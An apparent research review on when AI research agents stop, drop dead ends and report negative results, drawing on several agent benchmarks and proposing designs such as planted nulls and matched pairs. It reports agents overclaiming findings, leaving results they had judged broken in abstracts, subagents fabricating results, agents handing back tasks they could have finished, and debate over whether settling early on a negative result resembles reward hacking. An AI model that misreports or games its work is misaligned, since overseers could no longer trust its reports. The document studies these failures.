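The GO columns cover all GO decisions, including those without a NO-GO match, so they start below 92%. GPT-6 Astra improved most on NO-GO cases but also began to stop when it should have continued. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often checks fail in practice. Claude Fable 5.1 improved less on NO-GO cases but did no worse on GO cases. Even with permission, 12 of the 13 models got fewer than half of the NO-GO decisions right.

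### Five sets of instructions

The team then retested the models with the largest and smallest responses, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek, on 32 paired tasks. Each model attempted every task three times under each of five conditions, for a total of 960 runs. The conditions were the original instructions, the permission to stop, a paraphrase of that permission, a statement of which checks must pass before which analyses, and that statement with automatic warnings during the run.

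With permission, Astra got both sides right in an average of 10.0 of 16 matched pairs, up from 2.3. The paraphrase had nearly the same effect, so the original result didn't depend on one particular wording. DeepSeek hardly responded to either version, with NO-GO accuracy of 19% and 28%. Stating the rules raised its NO-GO accuracy by 25 points to 44% and barely changed its GO accuracy. The warnings added another five points, which could be chance.

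The same statement of rules made Astra worse. Its GO accuracy fell by 42 points, while its NO-GO accuracy rose by only 12, a gain that could be due to chance. So a sentence that helps one model stop at the right time can make another stop far too often. Since these two models were the extremes of the group, the replication gives little evidence about how a typical model would respond.

Agents can do much better when the instructions are clear. Peng and colleagues also built 16 genetics tasks and gave three OpenAI models a written protocol. The models decided correctly in 62 of 72 NO-GO cases. On first attempts, removing the explanation of what a failed check implies lowered the number of correct decisions from 20 to 17 out of 24. The genetics tasks differ from the industrial ones in other ways, so the protocol may not account for all of the improvement.

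### Judging a finished log

*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes a task about a dead end in machine-learning research. The agent reads the logs of five attempts to improve a text classifier by changing its learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). None has worked, and the results have levelled off. The agent must recommend whether the team should continue or try something else, and cite evidence from the logs.

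Wang and colleagues don't report a separate score for this task. It belongs to a group that also tests, for example, whether agents refuse to falsify data, and the best agents passed 76.9% of that group. The grading is somewhat noisy because it searches for particular words. In the falsification task, an agent built on Kimi K2.6 left the data unchanged and explained that altering it would be misconduct, but it failed because its written response lacked one of the expected refusal phrases.

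Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an agent can stop its own project. The task prompts the agent to consider stopping, but during its own project the agent has to think of this itself, probably several times and with incomplete evidence. Recommending a stop also completes the assignment, whereas stopping its own project usually means leaving the assignment unfinished. Zhang and colleagues found a large gap between these two situations. Their agents judged results correctly when asked but kept searching anyway.

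The task also has no matching version in which the right answer is to continue, so an agent that always recommends stopping would pass. Another task in the same benchmark does require the agent to continue, because faults in the code and settings caused the experiment to fail, but it concerns a different project.

### Why agents continue

Pressure to complete the task partly explains why agents continue when they should stop. Training rewards agents for finishing, and several models stopped much sooner when given an approved way to stop. But the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment could end honestly even without the handoff tool, and most models in DMAIC-Bench still continued wrongly when explicitly permitted to stop.

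Agents might also continue because they are poorly calibrated and overestimate their chance of success. Zhang and colleagues asked their smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing with a failed tool. Llama-3.1-8B underestimated the value of answering at once, but it also answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favored doing so. Better estimates alone would therefore not have been enough for this model, although stated probabilities may not reflect what drives an agent's choices. Calibration probably matters more for premature abandonment, as when Terra handed back tasks it could have finished.

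The most direct evidence is that agents fail to act on their own judgements. They call a result useless and search again, or report a failed check and run the analysis it rules out. Losing track of the evidence does not fully explain this, since the smaller models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did not stop in response to the evidence even when they could see a running count of their own useless results. Failure to act on judgements is itself more a description of the behaviour than an explanation, and training that rewards completion may be the cause.

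As in the stopping model, continuing may also be sensible when extra steps carry no penalty, and most of these experiments set a limit but no penalty per step. Zhang and colleagues tested a penalty by telling agents that each search would lose them 0.05 points, while a correct answer would earn 1. The smaller models still waited for the deadline, Qwen3-32B began to respond partly to the evidence, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. A penalty can therefore change when an agent stops without making that decision depend on the evidence.

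None of the four studies tested whether agents persist because they assume that every task has a solution. Permission to stop may work partly by weakening that assumption, since telling an agent that it may stop early also implies that some tasks should end early. The one-sentence experiment, which varies only what the agent is told about whether a solution exists, would help separate the effect of the assumption from the effect of the permission itself.

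## Abandoning an approach and reporting a negative result in open-ended research

In the experiments on stopping, the designers knew when an agent should stop because they had planted the fault or built the failed check. In open-ended research, nobody has determined in advance when the agent should stop. The agent has to decide whether an idea has failed, whether to try another, and what its failures show. If it writes up those failures, it reports a negative result, meaning a finding that an effect is absent or a method does not work, along with the evidence.

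### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is finished but not yet public, and the paper's authors grade its answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

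The team used two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas question is whether traits of a language model's personality can be separated, measured and controlled by changing the model's weights (its learned parameters). The TabPFN question is how to build a detector that warns when a certain type of model becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model credits, GPU credits, its own virtual computer and access to the web. It had 120 hours, later extended by 24, to write a paper worthy of a top conference.

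These questions come with a weaker feasibility guarantee than calibrated benchmark tasks do. Each had already led to a conference submission, and the original authors helped set budgets they thought sufficient. But they had spent much longer and used far more GPU time on their own papers, so nobody had shown that six days were enough.

The Personas paper scored 2 out of 6 (reject) and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). The agents did the engineering without help, including large literature reviews, repairs to failing GPU machines and hundreds of experiments. The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early ones, but the agents ran into trouble when those ideas stopped working.

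### The TabPFN run

TabPFN is a prior-fitted network, a type of model that makes predictions about tables. Given labelled rows, such as past patients with known outcomes, it predicts the labels of new rows in one pass, with no further training. If the new rows come from a different population, its predictions may get worse without warning. Standard tests can detect changes in the data, but they also flag harmless ones, such as a different scale of measurement. The agent had to design a detector that reacts only to harmful changes and exploits something specific to prior-fitted networks, such as their internal signals.

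The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. The paper reports that 110 hours remained before the original deadline, but the agent never changed its approach again. Instead, it reframed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

The agent then sent its drafts to AI reviewers. Ten rounds of review and revision each ended in a "Weak Reject", and it responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It submitted the final version with 59% of its model credits unspent. Even with two full days set aside for writing, it could have given its six approaches about four times as much work as they had received.

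Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have contributed to this outcome. The agent had to produce a paper and could not abstain, so a negative-result paper was probably the easiest way to finish once its ideas had failed. Permission to stop changed several models' behaviour in the experiments on stopping, and it might have done so here. But the lack of that permission doesn't explain why the agent never restarted, since a new approach could also have ended in a paper.

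### Dropping ideas too fast and keeping the project too long

The agent rejected its ideas too quickly, after tests on small or artificial datasets that were too weak to support such firm conclusions. It then took too long to give up on the paper that came out of those ideas, spending days polishing it while its reviewers kept rejecting it, even though the agent had the time and money to start again.

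The first mistake may not have been premature abandonment, because the rejected ideas might have failed anyway. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, wrote that in his experience the signals the agent tried do not work. The agent may therefore have judged each idea correctly, but without enough evidence.

The rejections from the agents' own blind reviewer were also weaker evidence than they seem. The reviewer never accepted a draft in either project, but both final papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. If it would have rejected any paper, its rejections gave the agents no reason to restart. Its comments were more useful because they identified many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most serious.

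The Personas agent made similar mistakes. It planned to compare three methods over 36–48 hours, but after early positive results with the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had intended to show that trained traits carry over to behaviour the training had not covered, but dropped this as its main finding after one early test found no effect. A later comparison with a rival method overturned the claim it chose instead. In the 24-hour extension it tried a new method, which failed in a nine-hour test.

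Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and rejected ideas quickly, so they ended up with their least interesting one. David Africa, an author of the original Personas paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

### A second model and the limits of two cases

To check that the results didn't depend on one model or its software, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own Codex system. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying one hypothesis after another, and began to scale up a candidate only when little money remained. It found and used a real dataset whose population had shifted, which was a clear improvement. But its experiments were again too small, and it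 too ended with a negative result and no new contribution.

Two questions and three full runs are enough to show that these failures happen, but not how often. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. The software also crashed and restarted the TabPFN agent's session 14 times, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the Personas agent had only five resets and did little better. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls the findings tentative, and they plan to test newer models.

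The study also has no human comparison. Kirgis and colleagues plausibly suggest that a human researcher might have backtracked earlier and more effectively, but no human attempted either question in six days.

### How much a failed test shows

The more likely a test was to succeed if an idea was good, the more its failure should lower confidence in the idea. Suppose an agent compares a new training method with the standard one by training several models with each. Scores vary even between runs of the same method because the random starting weights and the order of the data differ. The usual statistical test reports a difference only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real gain.

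Take a true gain of half a standard deviation. If repeated runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, that is a gain of 1 point. With five runs of each method, the power is only about 11%. A null result, meaning that the test found no significant difference, is then almost as likely when the method works as when it doesn't. For an agent that starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

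$$P(\text{gain} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{1 - \text{power}}{(1 - \text{power}) + 0.95}$$

where 0.95 is the chance of a null result if there is no gain.

| Runs of each method | Power | Belief in the gain after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 48% |
| 20 | 34% | 41% |
| 64 | 80% | 17% |
| 100 | 94% | 6% |

So a null result from five runs is very weak evidence against a gain of that size, while one from 64 runs is good evidence. Five runs would still detect a gain of two standard deviations about 79% of the time, so they are a sensible way to look for a large improvement, but they can't show that a modest one is absent.

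A report can show this with a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If the two averages are equal, the 95% interval extends about 1.46 standard deviations either side of zero after five runs of each method, and about 0.35 after 64 runs of each. The narrower interval excludes a gain of half a standard deviation. "We found no significant gain" accurately describes both results, but only the second shows that there is probably no gain worth having.

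### The "proof by example" objection

The TabPFN paper's main conclusion was that a model's internal signals can't provide a better detector. Nguyen called this generalization from a few failed signals "a huge leap" and "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

The step fails partly because the individual tests are weak. Suppose each of six independent approaches has a 20% chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 74%. After six null results from tests with 11% power, that chance is still 72%. With 80% power it would be 26%. Six failures can therefore be very little evidence that none of the approaches works. These figures don't measure how weak the agent's own tests were, because it was comparing detectors rather than training methods.

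Stronger tests would not have justified the conclusion either. Even six perfect experiments would rule out only six approaches, but the agent's claim covered every detector anyone might build from the model's internals. An AI reviewer had told the agent that a null result on six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that there is no advantage.

A claim about all detectors needs an argument that covers all of them, and one exists for part of the problem. The paper also concluded that no detector can catch concept shift, in which the correct labels change but the distribution of the inputs stays the same. A detector in this task sees the new rows without their labels, and under pure concept shift those rows have the same distribution as the old ones, so no detector has anything to respond to. That argument doesn't apply when the input distribution changes. For that case the agent had only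 its experiments, which supported a claim only about the signals it had tested.

Nguyen's low score had other causes too. The paper's recommended detector, which used only the model's outputs, closely resembled two earlier methods. Its performance also fell from 0.76 on artificial shifts to 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The review is therefore not evidence that experts would reject a well-supported negative result.

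### When the test itself is broken

More runs help only if the experiment tests the idea properly. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a hidden bug has removed any benefit the new method would have had. Starting from even odds, a null result from 64 runs of each method lowers belief in the gain to 31%, compared with 17% if a bug were ruled out. Even unlimited runs couldn't bring it below 23%, because if the bug exists, every run tests the broken version.

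*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports many experiments of this kind. The study ran eight agents on 100 research tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields, for a total of 800 runs of up to four hours each. A typical task describes what researchers already believed and what remained unexplained, but hides the source paper's conclusion.

In one run, MiniMax-M3 trained a model to guide a robot's grip. The published method used images of 4056 by 3040 pixels and 139 passes through the training data, but the agent cut these to 64 by 64 pixels and 12 passes. Its robot never picked up an object, compared with a success rate of 82–91% in the paper. The agent declared the strong form of its hypothesis falsified, although it listed the differences in resolution and training among the reasons for the gap.

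In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported that no model could detect a slipping object with more than 85% accuracy. It had generated the data itself and made the slips very small. Accuracy had reached 100% on an earlier version of the data with larger slips. The agent considered whether its data were unrealistically hard, then dismissed the concern for reasons that didn't address it.

MiniMax-M3 also concluded that one form of battery wear is practically undetectable from a standard voltage measurement, although a published study had detected it. The model reached this conclusion because of a tenfold error in units.

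A positive control would have exposed the grip and battery errors. It runs the experiment on a case where the effect is known to exist, to check that the experiment can detect it. An agent that can't reproduce a published success has reason to suspect its own setup before it reports that the method fails. The Personas project lacked such a control for one of its more interesting results, that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely. The agent never produced harmful behaviour in its setup at all, which Africa attributed largely to small training sets. The result could therefore mean that style alone is harmless, or that the training was too weak to have any effect.

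### Failures that change the question

An agent can also abandon an idea without saying so. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, took four machine-learning ideas through a chain of six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude models writing and running the code. Three projects failed. One was meant to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a planner that searches through possible actions. Training hit time limits after 1% of its steps, and the coding agent replaced the design with a simpler standard method. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift.

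Drifting to a simpler version of a method is worse than openly abandoning it, because any result is then about a different method. If the simpler version performs badly, that is no evidence against the original idea. The same project also used only one random seed, so its results couldn't distinguish a real difference from chance. In another case, the agents went on to test a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below its published level.

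After a failure, one agent in the system was supposed to decide whether to revise the idea, revise the hypotheses or ask for advice. It seldom ran because people ended most of the failed experiments themselves. The three failures therefore provide little evidence about whether agents can recognise a dead end, and that evidence comes from 2025 models.

The fourth project produced a publishable negative result. It tried to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, by measuring how much the meaning of the model's answers varies when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. The final paper reported that this detector fails and explained why. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference for papers with AI as first author, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this one. Reviewers praised the paper's careful measurements and its account of why the detector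 failed, but noted that it tested only one variant of the method on a few families of models.

The jailbreak paper's conclusion concerned a particular kind of detector, for which it had measurements and an explanation. The TabPFN agent tested about half a dozen signals and made a claim about all of them. But people supplied some of the judgement behind the jailbreak paper. They noticed faulty output the agents had missed, and one of two rounds of joint editing was meant to tone down optimistic claims.

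### Quitting and persisting across 800 runs

Fei and colleagues' study is large enough to show how often agents quit early or persist with a failing approach. An AI judge examined the code, logs and report from every run and labelled the failures. It marked premature termination in 16.1% of runs and persistence along a dead-end path in 20.2%. The table also includes overclaiming, the label for reports that exaggerate findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts. Each model had 100 runs, so the counts in the table are also percentages.

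| Model | Premature termination | Persisting on a dead end | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 21 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 11 | 86 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9 | 15 | 72 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 10 | 16 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 24 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17 | 20 | 88 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 23 | 28 | 80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 44 | 27 | 69 |

In the table, agents that rarely quit also tended to get stuck less often. Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5-mini had the highest counts for both failures, and Claude Opus 4.8 was low on both. If agents differed only in stubbornness, the pattern would be the opposite. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, but this suggests that better models are better at telling which obstacles matter, rather than just more patient.

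The label "premature termination" applies here when an agent gives up at the first sign of trouble in running its work, not when it weighs the evidence and decides an idea is hopeless. In one example, Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for its next instruction and stopped after about 65 seconds. The 16.1% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents drop good ideas after weak tests.

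One case that does resemble premature abandonment has a different label. GLM-5.2 was restoring damaged images when a strong existing model became extremely slow because processes the agent had shut down earlier were still blocking the GPU. The agent worked this out at one point in the run, but it blamed a hardware incompatibility anyway and switched to weaker models, which fell short of the published result.

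These rates are approximate. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues don't report its accuracy for each type of failure, and they have less confidence in labels that depend on judging an agent's reasoning. Time limits may also have caused some of the early endings.

### Honest reports and overstated conclusions

The agents in the shadow evaluations reported their experiments honestly, unlike InnovationEval's agents, which overstated their results. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to strengthen a conclusion. The agents started with more attractive claims and dropped them as the evidence went against them. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft. When a repeat of the TabPFN experiment on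 a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

That seems to conflict with Fei and colleagues' finding that the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, overclaimed in 86 of 100 runs. The two teams were partly looking for different things. A report can describe every experiment truthfully and still draw a conclusion that goes far beyond them, as the TabPFN paper did. The agents in the shadow evaluations also received repeated criticism over several days, which mostly led them to add caveats, while Fei and colleagues' agents had four hours and a final review of their own work. Two papers are also too few to establish a rate.

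An agent can also admit a flaw without correcting it. In 82.5% of Fei and colleagues' runs, the agent identified a serious problem in its own work and delivered the conclusion anyway. One agent reported that a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent wrote that the neural network was almost certainly broken and the result "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

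Some of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result resembles reward hacking, in which an agent earns credit without doing the intended work. The team rejected the label because nobody was deceived. The worry is still reasonable, since a negative result can be an easy way to complete a paper if nobody checks how strong the tests behind it are.

### Why the agents did not start again

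Kirgis and colleagues say the main problem was a lack of creative problem solving, because the agents had good ideas at first but couldn't find new ones or design stronger tests when those failed. Some of their coauthors instead see epistemic lock-in, meaning that the agent committed to one view of the problem and couldn't use feedback. Others blame faulty reasoning. Poor judgement about what counts as good research also contributed. The agents' reviewers mostly gave weak rejections to papers that the experts rejected outright, so the agents may not have realised how much their papers needed to improve.

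More generally, Fei and colleagues say that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", the habit of checking results, acting on problems and questioning the chosen path. They attribute this to the models because the same failures appeared in all eight agents. However, six of the eight ran in the same software, and the study didn't test whether a different setup could fix the problem.

Trehan and Chopra suggest that training data could explain models' weak judgement about dead ends. Researchers seldom publish their failed attempts or explain why an obvious approach doesn't work, so models have few examples of either to learn from. None of these studies tested this explanation.

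A fresh copy of the agent with no memory of the failed work should do better if the original was locked in, but not if it lacked creativity. The TabPFN agent used such copies for other jobs but rarely to restart. The run with GPT-5.6 Sol was a kind of fresh start, and it also ended without a working detector. That is slight evidence against lock-in as the whole explanation, although the second agent could have become locked in to its own ideas.

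More than one explanation may be right, because the TabPFN project produced neither a sound negative paper nor a working detector. The paper needed stronger tests and a narrower claim, both of which were matters of judgement. The agent probably needed a seventh idea to build a working detector, since Nguyen's experience suggests that better tests of the signals it tried would only have confirmed that they don't work.

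## How to build evaluations that contain dead ends

A benchmark can include dead ends only if its designers know which tasks can't be solved. A single working solution proves that a task is feasible, but infeasibility is harder to establish because an untried approach could still work after any number of failed attempts.

Suppose a task has a 50% chance of being feasible, and a competent team has a 30% chance of solving it if it is feasible. If three teams fail independently, the chance that the task is feasible falls to 26%, and after ten failures it is about 3%. But teams seldom fail independently, because they have read the same papers and try similar things. If half of all feasible tasks need an idea that nobody has had yet, the chance that this one is feasible stays above a third however many teams fail.

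A proof can sometimes show that a task has no solution. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) mentions the question of whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether it has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that none can, and the proof covers even algorithms that nobody has thought of. Machine learning has few theorems like this, so designers need some other certificate of infeasibility (evidence that a task has no valid solution). They can build the obstacle themselves, rely on a record of failed attempts, or use problems that nobody knows to be solvable or unsolvable.

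### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of a solvable task and a twin that lacks something the solution needs. FeasiGen makes such twins by removing tools. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider range of obstacles. It describes a task as a triple (q, e, τ), where q is the user's request, e the environment, such as files and databases, and τ the set of tools. The twin differs from the solvable task in exactly one of the three, often by a single name or database field. In one twin, the agent must confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version before summarising it, but the file's details give 2024 and the official registry gives 2025.

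An automated pipeline writes a solvable task and a plan of tool calls that completes it, then makes one change to produce a twin on which the agent is meant not to act. It replays the plan in the live environment and discards the pair if the plan fails. A model from a different family also looks for reasons the agent should act on the twin after all. A successful replay proves that the first task can be done, but finding no such reasons is only evidence that the agent shouldn't act on the twin. Three people each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94–98% of them well designed.

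Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs, counting a pair only if the agent handled both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that chooses at random can't average more than 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have declined. A model that completed the solvable task was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline its twin, so scores on solvable tasks are a poor predictor of how these models handle tasks they should decline.

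Models got 67% of pairs right when the twin lacked a necessary tool but only 28% when it contained conflicting evidence, so a benchmark built entirely from missing tools would make agents look better than they are. Many of the twins are not strictly infeasible, since an agent could carry out an ambiguous or risky request but should ask first.

A pair for machine-learning research takes more work to build. Suppose a model predicts from sensor readings whether a machine will break down within a month. Standard training gives 80% accuracy, and the task is to find a change to the training that raises it to 85%. The designers' own method reaches 88% by combining temperature with vibration, which is useless on its own. To make the twin, they shuffle the vibration column so that each machine has another machine's reading. The column keeps its average and spread but loses its connection to breakdowns.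 When the designers rerun their method on the twin, it reaches only 80%.

The rerun shows that one method has stopped working, but another might still succeed. If the data also include noise levels, and machines that vibrate more are louder, a method that uses noise could reach 85%. In FeasiGen, an encyclopedia could similarly replace a missing dictionary. The main weakness of matched pairs is that the designers have to know that what they removed was necessary, and usually their best evidence is that they looked for a substitute and found none.

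### Planted nulls

Designers can get a much stronger guarantee that a task is a dead end by generating the labels themselves. A planted null is an experiment in which they make sure the effect the agent is looking for does not exist.

The sensor example keeps the real readings and replaces the record of breakdowns. In both versions, a simple rule that the baseline learns perfectly, such as predicting a breakdown above a certain temperature, is right for 80% of machines. In the solvable version, half of the exceptions follow a second pattern in the readings and the other half are random, while in the unsolvable version all the exceptions are random.

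| | Solvable task | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that break the simple rule | 20% | 20% |
| Exceptions that follow a second pattern | Half | None |
| Baseline accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Target | 85% | 85% |

The highest possible accuracy comes from a standard result. If η(x) is the probability that a machine with readings x breaks down, the best any method can do is predict the likelier outcome each time, so

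$$\text{highest possible accuracy} = E[\max(\eta(x),\, 1 - \eta(x))]$$

where E is the average over all machines. In the twin, η(x) is either 0.8 or 0.2 for every machine, so the larger of the two probabilities is always 0.8. No method can average more than 80% on new machines, even with unlimited data and computing power.

The designers still have to show that a reference solution reaches 85% on the solvable version within the budget. They also need to keep the agent from seeing the test labels or the random seed that generated them. A fixed target helps because the agent might beat 80% by luck. On a test set of 1,000 machines, the best method's score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With 100,000 machines, this falls to 0.13 points, which makes reaching 85% by luck practically impossible.

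A good agent can find evidence of the null. It could train a second model to predict the baseline's mistakes, which should partly succeed in the solvable version and do no better than guessing in the twin. As a positive control, it could add a pattern to a copy of the data and check that its method detects that pattern. But the certificate doesn't show that an agent could recognise the null within its budget. If the second pattern is too intricate for the agent to detect, the two versions look the same to it, and expecting different decisions would be unfair.

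Designers can also plant a null in the training set-up. Suppose they ask how much a new loss function improves a model, and the new loss is the old one plus a term that doesn't depend on the model's weights. The two losses have the same gradient, the quantity that determines how training changes the weights:

$$\nabla_w\,(L(w) + c) = \nabla_w L(w)$$

Training is then the same under both, so any difference between runs is due to chance. An agent that works this out on paper gets the right answer using almost no compute.

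The weakness of planted nulls is that they are artificial. Real training ideas more often fail because the gain is too small to matter or because another part of the system already provides it, and seldom because the labels are random. Success on planted nulls would show that an agent can recognise the absence of an effect in a clean case, which is necessary for judging messier cases but may not be enough.

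### Real failed projects

Ideas that competent teams tried and dropped are a more realistic source of dead ends. Teams would register each project before it began, with a goal and a budget, and keep the code, data and logs whatever the outcome. The evaluation's designers would later give an agent the same starting point and hide the rest of the record. Successful projects from the same teams, in the same format, would serve as the solvable tasks. The record is the certificate that a task is a dead end, and its strength depends on how many attempts the team made, how small an effect its tests could have detected, and whether anyone else got the same result.

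Existing datasets are some way from this, and several compare ideas in pairs. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can predict which of two ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. Its system chose correctly 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects, against 50% for guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 9,722 ideas from 1,918 leaderboards in language processing and labels each pair by which idea scored higher on a particular benchmark.

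The losing idea in such a pair may be a good method that came second rather than a dead end. Leaderboards also mostly list methods that somebody thought worth publishing. Predicting the winner means judging an idea before any work begins, so an agent that does it well might start fewer hopeless projects but could still be bad at abandoning one.

Rejection is a poor label for an idea that doesn't work, so rejected papers are an unreliable source of failures. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) analyses 1,947 papers from major machine-learning conferences, some of them rejected, and finds that the rejected papers don't follow a separate set of strategies. It treats them as evidence about weak versions of an approach and cases at its limits.

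Automated research systems produce many failed ideas. The system in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) tried about ten ideas for each one that worked. The report also cites a larger project, DeepScientist, in which about 5,000 ideas led to 21 genuine innovations, or 0.4%. The rates aren't comparable because the second sets a higher bar for success, but together the projects produced thousands of failures. Some of those ideas may have failed because the system implemented them badly, so designers would need to rerun at least a sample to check.

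Evaluation builders could also create dead ends deliberately. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) includes a prompt for getting a model to suggest changes to a working solution that should worsen its score by a few percent. Each change must be one that a competent researcher might propose in good faith, with no bugs or absurd settings. Running the changes shows which ones actually worsen the score. These dead ends are small because an agent can undo a single bad change in one step, so they are better for testing whether an agent will drop an approach than whether it will drop a project.

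A serious weakness of using real failures as dead ends is that a method labeled a dead end may actually work. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's experiments with SDPO in InnovationEval gave negative results, although the method works. A designer who took those experiments as the record of a failed project would have wrongly included SDPO in the benchmark as a dead end.

### Open problems with an automatic checker

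Designers can also use problems that nobody has solved, provided that a program can recognise a solution. InnoGym counts any valid solution to such a problem as a breakthrough, but Zhang and colleagues left these problems out because they are difficult to grade. An automatic checker can confirm a success, but it can't show whether a failure means that the problem is hard or that it is impossible.

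FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, is built this way. Mathematicians propose unsolved problems, an editorial board reviews their importance, and each problem comes with a program that checks answers. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the team tests each checker on variants of the problem whose solutions are known, which is a useful substitute for a reference solution because no one has to solve the original problem first. Contributors estimate that the best-placed mathematician would need between 1–4 weeks and 3–10 years for an even chance of success, depending on the problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*.

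Epoch says that some of the problems probably have no solution. Based on very rough guesses about each one, it estimates that the share is very likely at least 10% and probably under 40%. It excluded problems where mathematicians agree that no solution exists, but kept those where opinion is unsettled. Most of the problems ask for a mathematical object with particular properties, and the checker can confirm that an object has them but not that no such object exists. Epoch still marks a problem as solved by AI if mathematicians accept an AI's proof that no solution exists.

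An agent's failure on one of these problems is weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable. Suppose 25% are unsolvable and an agent solves 10% of the set. About 28% of the remaining problems are unsolvable, hardly more than the original 25%. The benchmark is therefore good for detecting discoveries but can't show whether an agent was right to give up on a particular problem.

The same limit applies on a larger scale to OpenAI's release of October 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them (about 9%). Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved (about 6% of the 4,000) and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs. The solved problems had all been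 open until then, so past failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that it can't be solved.

The other 3,600 or so problems might be impossible as posed, or need a better model or a longer attempt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how it behaved when an approach failed.

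Some dead ends are easier to verify in mathematics than in machine learning. About a fifth of the 372 results are counterexamples, which show that a conjecture is false. If a task asks the agent to prove or disprove a statement, a proof checker can confirm either answer. The agent can therefore sometimes prove that a goal is impossible, which it can rarely do for a training method that doesn't work.

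*Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea beyond mathematics. The team collected 423 practical problems from a survey of 561 industries and chose 20 for a benchmark called TRACES. Some have outcomes already known but hidden from the agent, and the team will judge others as new evidence appears. Every problem needs a criterion for recognising or refuting a proposed answer, even if no answer is known.

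Because the outcome may take years to be known, a judge also grades the record of the work on six qualities: use of tools, repair of errors, consideration of alternatives, coherence, evidence and scope. The judge doesn't know the outcome or which system did the work. An agent can therefore get credit for a careful investigation that finds nothing. The TabPFN agent's paper would presumably score poorly on scope because it makes a claim about all detectors. However, none of the six qualities directly measures whether the agent stopped at the right time.

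### Mixing solvable and infeasible tasks

Agents should know that some tasks may have no solution, since otherwise the benchmark implies that every task is solvable, but they shouldn't know how many. If every matched pair is complete, half the tasks are unsolvable, and an agent that knows this could stop on whichever half looks harder. Designers can leave out some of the twins and change the proportion between releases. Agents should also start each attempt with no memory of the others, because an agent that has seen both members of a pair can compare them. In a separate experiment, designers could give agents the true proportion and test whether they use it well.

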